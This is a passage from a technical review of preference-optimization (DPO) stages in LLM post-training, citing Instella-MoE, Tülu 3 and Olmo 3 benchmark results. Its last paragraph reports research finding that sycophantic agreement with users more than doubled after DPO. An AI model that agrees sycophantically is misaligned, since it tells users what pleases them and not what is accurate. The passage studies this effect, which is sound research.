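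Each recipe can produce a working model at a cost its developers would accept, but the models also differ in their data, size and intended use, so these choices are not evidence that the alternative would have been worse. For example, Mellum 2's developers skipped a reward model for a reason that would not apply to open-ended chat. The reports are also not fully independent, because Instella-MoE's developers used Olmo 3's public preference dataset.

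Developers also tend to leave failed attempts out of their reports, but the Instella-MoE report describes one. DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. During training, a balancing mechanism spreads tokens across the experts. It was set up for much higher learning rates than DPO used, and it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With balancing switched off, the top-ranked expert changed for only 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning. If the developers had stopped after the first run, they might have dropped DPO because of a problem with their settings.

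### Results with and without the DPO stage

Scores from each stage of one model's training are better evidence than a developer's choice of training recipe, because the base model and benchmarks stay the same. In Tülu 3, online training after DPO raised the 8B model's average score from 64.4 to 64.8 and the 70B model's from 75.9 to 76.0. The 8B model improved mainly in the skills that the online training targeted. Its GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3, while its safety score fell by 1.7.

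The online stage contributed more in Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues report that it improved on the DPO models by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. Comparing scores before and after the online stage can understate DPO's contribution if DPO makes that stage more effective.

Developers can measure what DPO contributes by starting online training from both the SFT model and the DPO model. Lambert and colleagues did this with GSM8K problems. Both runs reached the same training reward, but the run from the SFT model moved further in KL divergence. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores. Ettinger and colleagues made a similar comparison for Olmo 3 and also found that the DPO model was the better starting point.

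This comparison is the most direct evidence for keeping DPO as a stage, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the preference data. The run with DPO also gets more training. In Olmo 3 7B Think, the DPO stage used about 3% as many GPU hours as the online stage, so extra compute is unlikely to explain its benefit. The additional responses from Qwen3-32B are a more plausible explanation. Replacing the DPO stage with online preference training on the same prompts would test the method more directly.

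Average scores can also miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through online training. Training only on preference pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on delta-learning pairs.
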